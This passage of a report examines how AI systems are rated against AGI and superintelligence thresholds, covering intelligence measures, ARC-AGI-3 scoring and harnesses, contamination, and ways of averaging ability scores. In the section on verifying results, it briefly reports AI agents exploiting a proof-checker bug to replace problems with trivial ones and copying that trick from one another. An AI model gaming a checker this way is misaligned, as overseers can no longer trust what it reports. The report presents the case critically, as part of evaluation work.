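Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A complicated formula produces the same four numbers followed by 58, but few people would choose it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights can decide which agent scores higher, and they depend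 on program length, which varies with the programming language. If a different language described X in one bit, X's weight would double and Agent A would win by 0.50 to 0.43.

No one can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and even finding the K of one is impossible in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every program that does. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more and more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value. They built a prototype test that uses a sample of environments.

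AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could run exactly, has the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues use it as the far end of a continuum that passes through AGI and superintelligence. But nobody knows what a person would score, so a rater can't use the formula to find where on the continuum AGI or superintelligence begins.

### Uncapped scores for particular tasks

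A less ambitious approach is to remove the maximum score from an ordinary test. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) does this with 69 mathematical problems whose best possible answers are unknown. In one, the system must build the largest network it can in which each point has at most four links and any two points are at most five links apart. A program checks that the network meets both limits, then divides its number of points by that of the reference answer, the published record of 364. GPT-6 Astra, without tools, built a network of 203 points and scored 0.56. A network of 400 points would have scored 1.10.

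The reference is a published record for 30 of the problems. Zhang generated reference answers for the other 39 with standard algorithms, and these may be weaker than the best published ones. A model that matches the references on average gets an overall score of 100.

| Model (high reasoning effort) | Overall score | Average ratio to 30 published records | Average ratio to 39 generated references |
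|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra with code and web access | 143 | 0.998 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with code and web access | 180 | 0.985 | 2.43 |

None of the nine models Zhang tested beat any of the 30 published records. Opus 5.5 got its overall score of 180, which looks far beyond human level, by beating the generated references. The near-perfect ratios to the published records are also hard to interpret, since a model with web access may be able to look up a record and copy it.

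Mathematics can also provide a limit that doesn't depend on human performance. For 64 of the problems, there is a proven limit that no answer can exceed, though the best possible answer may fall short of it. Zhang calculated, on a logarithmic scale, how much of the distance from the reference to the limit each model covered. Opus 5.5 with tools had the best average, 7.5%. This method can measure gaps beyond human level, but only where someone has proved a limit.

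Other tests with "superintelligence" in their names may measure something else. *ASI-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can still do research as people withdraw guidance on methods. That is a useful measure of independence, but human scientists also work without such guidance, so independence alone wouldn't make a system superhuman.

### Thresholds based on self-improvement

Some people expect superintelligence to come from AI that improves itself, so they want to rate the improvement directly. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a scale named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. It runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-5, superintelligence. AAI-3 is "baby AGI" and AAI-4 is full AGI. Ten axes, each scored from 0 to 1, supply many of the criteria:

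| Axis | What it measures | Minimum for AAI-3 | Minimum for AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions without interruption | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | Share of task families covered | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | Length of chains of dependent steps | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | Retention over days, and retrieval | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools, and success when they change | 0.70 | 0.80 |
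| Self-revision | Gains from changes the system makes to itself | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sociality | Benefit from several agents working together | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment | Reliable and safe physical action | Optional | Optional |
| World model | Accuracy of stated probabilities | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks completed per dollar | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The self-improvement coefficient, κ (kappa), is the increase in a system's overall index for each unit of resources it spends on its own initiative. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while the system spends 10 units, κ is 0.006. To reach AAI-2, a system must keep κ above zero for seven days in at least one domain. It must also retain 80% of its performance for a week, without human repairs, while testers change the websites and software it relies on. For AAI-3, it must find and install a new tool that improves its results, and the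 improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool, which shows that the tool caused the gain.

Chojecki offers all of the thresholds as defaults, without evidence that, for example, a planning score of 0.90 marks a more important boundary than 0.85. AAI-3 and AAI-4 also require κ to reach a minimum value, κ*, which testers have to announce in advance, but Chojecki doesn't suggest a number. None of the axes has been measured on a real system. The example scores are invented, and two of them contradict the scale's formula. The index multiplies the axis scores together, so a zero on any axis should make the index zero, but two systems with zeros have indexes of 0.13 and 0.40.

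The scale still depends on human performance at the top. Each axis stops at 1, which testers might set at the performance of an expert team. A system that reached 1 on every axis would have a κ of zero even if it kept improving. For AAI-5, Chojecki therefore returns to comparing systems directly with groups of human experts. The system has to beat them in every family of tasks by a margin such as two standard errors, so that testers can be more confident the lead isn't due to chance.

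That margin doesn't show how large the lead is. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the system's lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. The system needs an average lead of 0.04 to pass with 25 tasks, but only 0.01 with 400. It could therefore pass this part of the superintelligence test with a very small average lead over the experts, if the test had enough tasks.

Chojecki also proves that a system at AAI-3 will eventually reach AAI-5 under certain conditions. Among other things, every axis must keep improving at some minimum rate until it passes its threshold, and the system's lead over the experts must keep growing until it is large enough. These conditions assume that progress doesn't stall, so the proof can't be used to determine whether it would.

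### Lists of achievements

A rater can avoid scales altogether by listing achievements expected only of a superintelligence. *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) lists fifty and marks each as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved. They include a major new mathematical proof, a new chemical element, a $1 billion company run by AI, faster-than-light travel and the elimination of crime.

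Many items on the list aren't abilities. Whether a country introduces a universal basic income, for example, depends on its politics as well as its technology. Faster-than-light travel may be physically impossible, in which case no system, however intelligent, could complete the list. Thompson also defines superintelligence as performance at the level of a human expert in practically any field, a lower bar than the definitions by Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues. A system could meet his definition without achieving most of the items.

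Thompson publishes a dated reason for each change, which lets readers check his decisions. In November 2026, he recorded that 48 AI agents had found a probable Maya site in Mexico by analysing laser scans of the jungle. Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History had said it did not know of the site. Thompson withdrew the entry after learning that archaeologists had published a map of the site in 2025, in a paper the agents had missed. The agents had correctly identified a site, but the item required a discovery that no one else had already made.

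He stopped tracking mathematical achievements in May 2026. Two of his fifty items concern mathematics, which has since produced some of the clearest examples of AI surpassing what people had achieved.

### What does solving an open problem establish?

Three results from 2026 show how much one superhuman achievement can contribute to a matrix. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

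By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials, such as x² + 3y, to turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if such a function's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can reverse the function.

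In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in The Quantum Insider, explains that the proof means a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

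These results are stronger evidence than a top exam score, because a system that solves a famous open problem has outperformed everyone who has tried to solve it, not just the people who took a particular exam. On the unit distance problem, an AI system succeeded where mathematicians had failed for 80 years. That justifies a "met" mark for a criterion such as "has solved a major open problem".

A solved problem doesn't justify a percentage for mathematics, because it comes without a list of the problems the system failed to solve. It also doesn't show that the system has quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a proof from a three-day run might reflect an idea no person would have had, or a great deal of competent work done very quickly. In the Aaronson-Ambainis case, the rating applies to the whole research system, not just to the model inside it.

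Even within mathematics, performance is uneven. In September 2026, four months after the unit distance result, Zhang found that models set no new records on the 30 problems that had published records. Limited effort may partly explain this, since the models had one attempt at each problem, and at most two hours when they had tools. But a rater who saw only the famous results would probably have predicted a better score.

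The results provide even less evidence about the other rows, since a model's proofs don't show whether it can remember last week's conversation or handle a dispute between colleagues. A mathematical conjecture is also unusually well specified. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is incomplete, conditions that a proof doesn't test.

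### Checking results that people couldn't produce

A result can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. To confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematician can calculate the determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output, so the function has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the 2026 example was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

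Long proofs take more work to check. Nine outside mathematicians verified the unit distance result. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a formal proof, certified the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

Automatic checkers can have bugs, so they need to be checked too. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Raters can reduce this risk by confirming that the formal statement matches the original problem and by using a second, independent checker, as Zhang did.

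Scientific claims need evidence, which people can get by testing predictions. Thompson lists a possible planet that Rishit Vora, a software engineer with no training in astronomy, found with Anthropic's Claude Code. The evidence is a slight, regular dimming of a star. Vora published the times of future dips, so astronomers can confirm the planet or rule it out with telescopes in February and May 2027. The same method would work for a theory that no scientist could have devised, as long as it made testable predictions.

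Some rows have no test that could show whether a system surpasses human experts. If a system recommended an economic policy that experts thought was mistaken, the system might be wrong or might understand something they didn't. The outcome could take decades to appear, and even then no one would know what would have happened under a different policy. A rater could reasonably enter "superhuman" for mathematics and "unknown" for policy advice.

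## How does test evidence become a rating?

To fill a cell from a test, someone has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the scoring rule and the test conditions, and then decide how far to trust the result. Each choice can change the same system's rating. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, depending on the harness. Six months earlier, in March 2026, frontier models had scored below 1%.

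### Choosing the tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, the non-profit that makes the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the test's 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

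The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would need only basic ideas, such as knowing that objects persist, collide and fall. They also tested each game with random moves to check that luck would almost never win a level after the first.

ARC Prize had about ten people try each candidate game, and a game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore partly a result of this selection.

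ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" ones, and keeps another 55 for its competition. A model's score depends on the set. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same harness. That fits the technical report, which describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy, as of November 2026, describes them as harder. Until ARC Prize resolves this contradiction, nobody can safely compare one model's public score with another's semi-private score.

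### Choosing the people

ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes, saw each game only once, and earned a fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. It excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through with little effort.

A typical person does not score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

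OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same game logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48%. A forum user, momom2, roughly estimated 40% to 80% from the technical report's graphs. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human score, but the many failed attempts make its estimate much more plausible than Alberto's.

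A score of 100% means completing every level about as efficiently as the human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In the game that 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level depends on only those two.

The choice of human baseline can reverse a met/not met mark. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is far below 100%, but above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. This comparison is rough, because the estimate is for the public games and Astra's score is for the semi-private ones. A matrix-maker who wants to know whether a system learns as well as a typical visitor to the test centre should use the average of all testers. ARC Prize's baseline is a higher standard because it reflects the performance of people who worked the game out.

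### Turning actions into a score

For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with the human baseline and squares the result:

**Level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²**

In November 2026, ARC Prize's documentation still specified a score of zero for any level the system doesn't complete and a maximum score of 115% for each level.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. But on April 14, 2026, it became the median player, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize explained that luck had too much influence on the old baseline. In at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so one lucky run could set a standard that good reasoning alone couldn't match.

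Suppose that the second-best player completes a level in 10 actions and the median player in 16. The table shows how the change would affect a system's score on that level:

| System's actions | Score against a baseline of 10 | Score against a baseline of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39% | 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 40 | 6% | 16% |
| Level not completed | 0% | 0% |

A system that takes 20 actions gains 39 points without playing any better. In practice, though, ARC Prize found that this change and a simultaneous increase in the maximum level score, from 100% to 115%, together raised scores by about half a percentage point. The small increase is unsurprising because the AI systems of the time completed very few levels, and an uncompleted level scores zero against any baseline.

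Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Squaring is controversial. Without it, a system that took twice as many actions as the baseline would get half marks, which the designers thought too generous to systems that try everything until something works. momom2 objects that the rule punishes below-human play for no good reason and makes the score informative only near human level. Squaring makes the weaker of two systems look much further behind on a level, though it doesn't change which did better. It also makes the average harder to interpret, because a system can score 25% either by completing every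 level with twice the baseline number of actions or by playing a quarter of the games perfectly and completing no levels in the rest.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. But models must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on the second level never reaches the later ones, which carry more weight.

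The rule counts only actions, not money or computation. With its provider's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The cap keeps most of this lead out of the score. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses. If "as efficiently as a human" referred to cost, Astra would be about 27 times less efficient than the testers.

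### Which harness should count?

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it writes, but not the private reasoning behind each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

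The table combines ARC Prize's figures with later scores from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Alberto, and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March | 0.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
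| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI argued for memory features in July, after investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its own products.

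The standard harness is meant partly to make comparisons between companies fair. If each developer supplies its own memory system, a difference in scores may come from the memory system or from the model. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. OpenAI announced an "AGI era" with Astra's 99.9%, and news reports widely compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3%, from OpenAI's setup and the public games, with Opus 5's 30.2%, which apparently came from the standard harness and the semi-private games.

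The Provider Adapter seems better for comparing a system with people, because the human testers could remember from one turn to the next why they had made a move. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, because everything except the model stays the same. A matrix that makes both comparisons needs both scores.

### Rating a model or a whole system

Harnesses can do much more than preserve memory. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University, so the text format in which models receive the games hadn't caused the 0% score. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with and without the harness, which suggests that the harness contained its designers'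 knowledge of how to play certain kinds of game rather than a general ability to learn.

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, responded to OpenAI that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

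The line is easy to draw for the Provider Adapter, which uses ordinary features of OpenAI's service, but harder to draw for harnesses that let the model write and run programs. When ARC Prize gave Astra such a harness, the model built maze solvers, simulators and other tools for each game. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

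Burnell and colleagues would rate the whole system partly because rating only part of it may soon be impractical. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not be separable. ARC-AGI-3 already has this problem because a model may use tools behind its developer's interface without ARC Prize knowing, so even the "standard" score may measure more than the model.

### How certain is the number?

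Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in a rating: the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended ability, and randomness in the system's answers. Randomness is the easiest to measure, by repeating the test, but ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once because the runs are expensive.

GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show why repetition would help:

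| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Each setting was run only once, so it's unclear whether a little reasoning lowered the score or one of the runs was a fluke. The well-known 99.9% score is the best of six results. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other.

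The choice of games adds more uncertainty. A score is an average over 55 games, and a different 55 would have produced a different average. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For an average of 0.627 on games scored from 0 to 1, it is at most √(0.627 × 0.373 ÷ 55), or 0.065. If the games were a random sample of all those ARC Prize might have made, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be up to 13 points either way. The gap between Astra's two harnesses is much too large for the choice of games to explain. The 7.6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is less conclusive, but both played the same games, so comparing their results game by game would give a more precise answer.

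Repeating a test and keeping only the better result inflates the score. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 60% or 80% on each run. Its average is 70%, but the better of two runs averages 75%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version of this rule in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used another model, Fable 5, to rerun every game that scored below 80%, and kept the higher score for each game. They disclosed the rule, so readers can see that the 99% comes from two models and from choosing the higher scores. It would therefore be wrong to label a matrix cell "Opus 4.8: 99%".

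An average is also a poor measure of reliability. Suppose that System E always fails the same three questions out of a hundred, while System F has a 3% chance of failing any question each time it tries. Both average 97% on a single attempt. If a question counts only when a system answers it correctly ten times in a row, System E still scores 97%, but System F scores about 74%.

Real systems can behave like System F. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system may produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one with several steps. A rater who has only a single-try average can't tell which kind of system produced it.

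How people will use the system determines whether the matrix should give the single-try score or the score for repeated success. Someone who can check each answer and ask again may care more about the single-try score. A system that carries out hundreds of steps unsupervised must be consistent, because one mistake can spoil every later step. A fair comparison would score people the same way, since they also make careless mistakes.

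### Has the system seen the test before?

The earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks consisted of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers kept the test puzzles private and made each one different so models couldn't memorise the answers.

That protection weakened as models improved. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of numbers but not the benchmark's name or its colour code. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching that code. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training.

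This doesn't mean that Gemini had seen the answers. The report describes a subtler form of contamination, in which a developer has a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. Training on millions of these puzzles could make the format so familiar to a model that even an unseen puzzle is not very new to it. A search for copied questions wouldn't detect this, because no questions were copied. The report argues that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

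Private questions can also leak. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize must send the questions to the company's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges this risk for the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize now requires companies to agree not to retain the data, and it also compares public and semi-private scores. If the two sets were equally hard, a much higher public score would suggest that the model had trained on the published games. This check is difficult to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the statements about which set is harder contradict each other.

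ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and published a much smaller share of the games. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. This makes practice on the public games less useful, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. ARC Prize can read a harness's code but can't inspect a company's training data. Its analysis of GPT-6 Astra reports no sign like Gemini's colour code, but this is weak reassurance because a model could train on similar games without showing such a sign.

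### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A rater can put even a precise score in the wrong row of the matrix. ARC Prize intends its benchmarks to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general ability well, a model that improved enormously on it should also improve on other tests. GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure general ability well. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which is the same as the model it replaced. Astra did better on long office tasks and invented fewer facts, but got worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long texts.

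Results from specialised systems support the same conclusion. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.6%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard harness, though probably on different games. On the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.7%, compared with 24% for the winner of the previous year's competition. A model that small can do well at these puzzles without being able to do much else.

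Many untrained people can pass the benchmark, so a score below 1% still shows a real gap in a model, unless the harness caused the low score. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can achieve one without general learning ability. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

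Other benchmarks have similar problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Many tested an abstract quality, such as reasoning or safety, with a missing or disputed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The review doesn't show what share of the benchmarks are valid, which would require a separate study of each one. But if a benchmark's makers haven't defined the ability it tests, a rater can't tell whether the score belongs in a given row.

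A rater can check benchmark scores against performance at the work they are supposed to predict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Results from one organisation's tasks can't establish how useful the models are elsewhere, but they show that a leading benchmark score isn't enough to mark a row such as "does a researcher's job" as met.

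## What happens when the ratings are combined into one number?

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate an AGI Score as the unweighted average of scores for ten abilities. As shares of the maximum, GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.7, so the average is 0.57, or 57%.

Many different profiles have the same average. A system that scored 57% on every ability would have the same AGI Score as GPT-5, but it would be much worse at mathematics and much better at forming memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

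An average can hide a score of zero because it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, which is called compensatory aggregation. Ten more points for mathematics cancel out ten fewer for memory, even if mathematical skill is little use to a system that can't remember anything.

### Equal weights are a choice too

Even with equal weights, an average depends on how the maker of the matrix divides abilities into rows. If someone merged the AGI Score's three memory rows into one and averaged the resulting eight rows, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 65%.

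Weights can also decide which of two systems comes out ahead. Here are the averages for Systems A and B, from the invented matrix at the start:

| Weights | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All four criteria equal | 65% | 65% |
| Mathematics counts double | 71% | 66% |
| Long-term memory counts double | 55% | 63% |

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that the weights in an average determine how much a gain in one score offsets a loss in another. If memory has twice the weight of mathematics, a one-point gain in memory offsets a two-point loss in mathematics. People who choose such weights often mean instead that memory is more important. The handbook recommends trying several plausible sets of weights and reporting how much the ranking changes.

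If one system scores at least as high as another on every row, no set of weights can put it behind. GPT-5, for example, scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities. A rater can check for this before arguing about weights, though the size of the lead still depends on them.

### An average that gives less credit for strengths

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system should not count as general if it fails completely at an essential ability, however strong it is elsewhere. In people, reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on long-term memory. In a complex machine, the weakest part may limit the whole. He therefore replaces the plain average with the generalised mean, a family of averages that includes stricter ones:

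**M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)**

- **s₁** to **sₙ** are the system's scores.
- **n** is the number of scores.
- **p** controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. The lower p is, the less they can.

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It doesn't work when p is exactly 0, because it would require dividing by zero, but as p gets closer to 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. To find this, one multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. Here are the main cases for Systems A and B:

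| p | Name | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 65% | 65% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 53% | 65% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 38% | 64% |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 15% | 55% |

System B's abilities are fairly even, so its result hardly changes until p is very low. System A's result falls quickly as p decreases because it scores 15% on long-term memory.

No single value of p is obviously correct. Fourati considers the minimum impractical because it changes only when the weakest ability does. Instead of choosing one value, he draws a curve of M(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and uses its average height, which he calls the area under the curve:

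**Area measure = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1**

This gives System A 52% and System B 65%. Fourati reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He calculates the GPT-5 figure from a total of 58%, but the published total is 57%, which gives 23%.

In 2010 the United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. It replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. The index's health scale starts at a life expectancy of 20 years, far below that of any country, so no country gets a zero for health. AI systems do get zeros, which is a problem because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other ratings are.

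### What a zero does to the result

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with a tiny positive number, 0.000001, which he calls a floor. He suggests thinking of it as the smallest ability a test could detect, but he has no measurement behind this particular number. The table shows what happens to GPT-5 with other floors, starting from its ten published scores:

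| Floor | Geometric mean | Area measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.000000001 | 8% | 22% |

The geometric mean falls from 31% to 8% as the floor shrinks, even though GPT-5 is the same in every row and no memory test could distinguish these floors. Smaller floors still would push the mean further towards zero. The scale matters for the same reason. Fourati's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of 0.000001 would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. His published figure of 16% fits a scale from 0 to 1.

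The area measure is much steadier, settling at about 22% as the floor shrinks. When p is clearly above zero, a tiny score adds almost nothing to the sum, so its exact size hardly matters. A tiny score pulls the result down to almost nothing when p is clearly below zero, so about 97% of GPT-5's area comes from the half of the curve where p is positive. A small floor is therefore not a serious objection to the area measure.

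A more serious problem is how much depends on whether a score is exactly zero. Suppose that GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for long-term memory storage:

| Points for memory storage | Ordinary average | Area measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 23% |
| 1 | 58% | 48% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% |

The first point would add 25 percentage points to the area measure, more than doubling it, while the other nine together would add only 13. Two graders may disagree about one point, and a system that remembers something can still score zero in this framework, because zero means only that it missed every pass mark. The area measure is a poor way to track progress because one grader's decision can change it so much.

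The same thing happens within an ability. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning despite a zero for one of the five parts, adaptation, which is a card-sorting test worth one point. When Fourati combines the parts with a geometric mean, that zero lowers the 70% to 19%, or to 5% if the parts count equally. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's generality, but the drop could equally well show that the geometric mean is too harsh for scores with many zeros.

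It isn't clear that every ability in the list is essential, either. A person blind from birth would score zero for visual processing. With full marks for everything else, they would average 90% but have an area measure of only 38%, lower than that of a system scoring 40% for every ability. Few people would accept that as a ranking of general intelligence.

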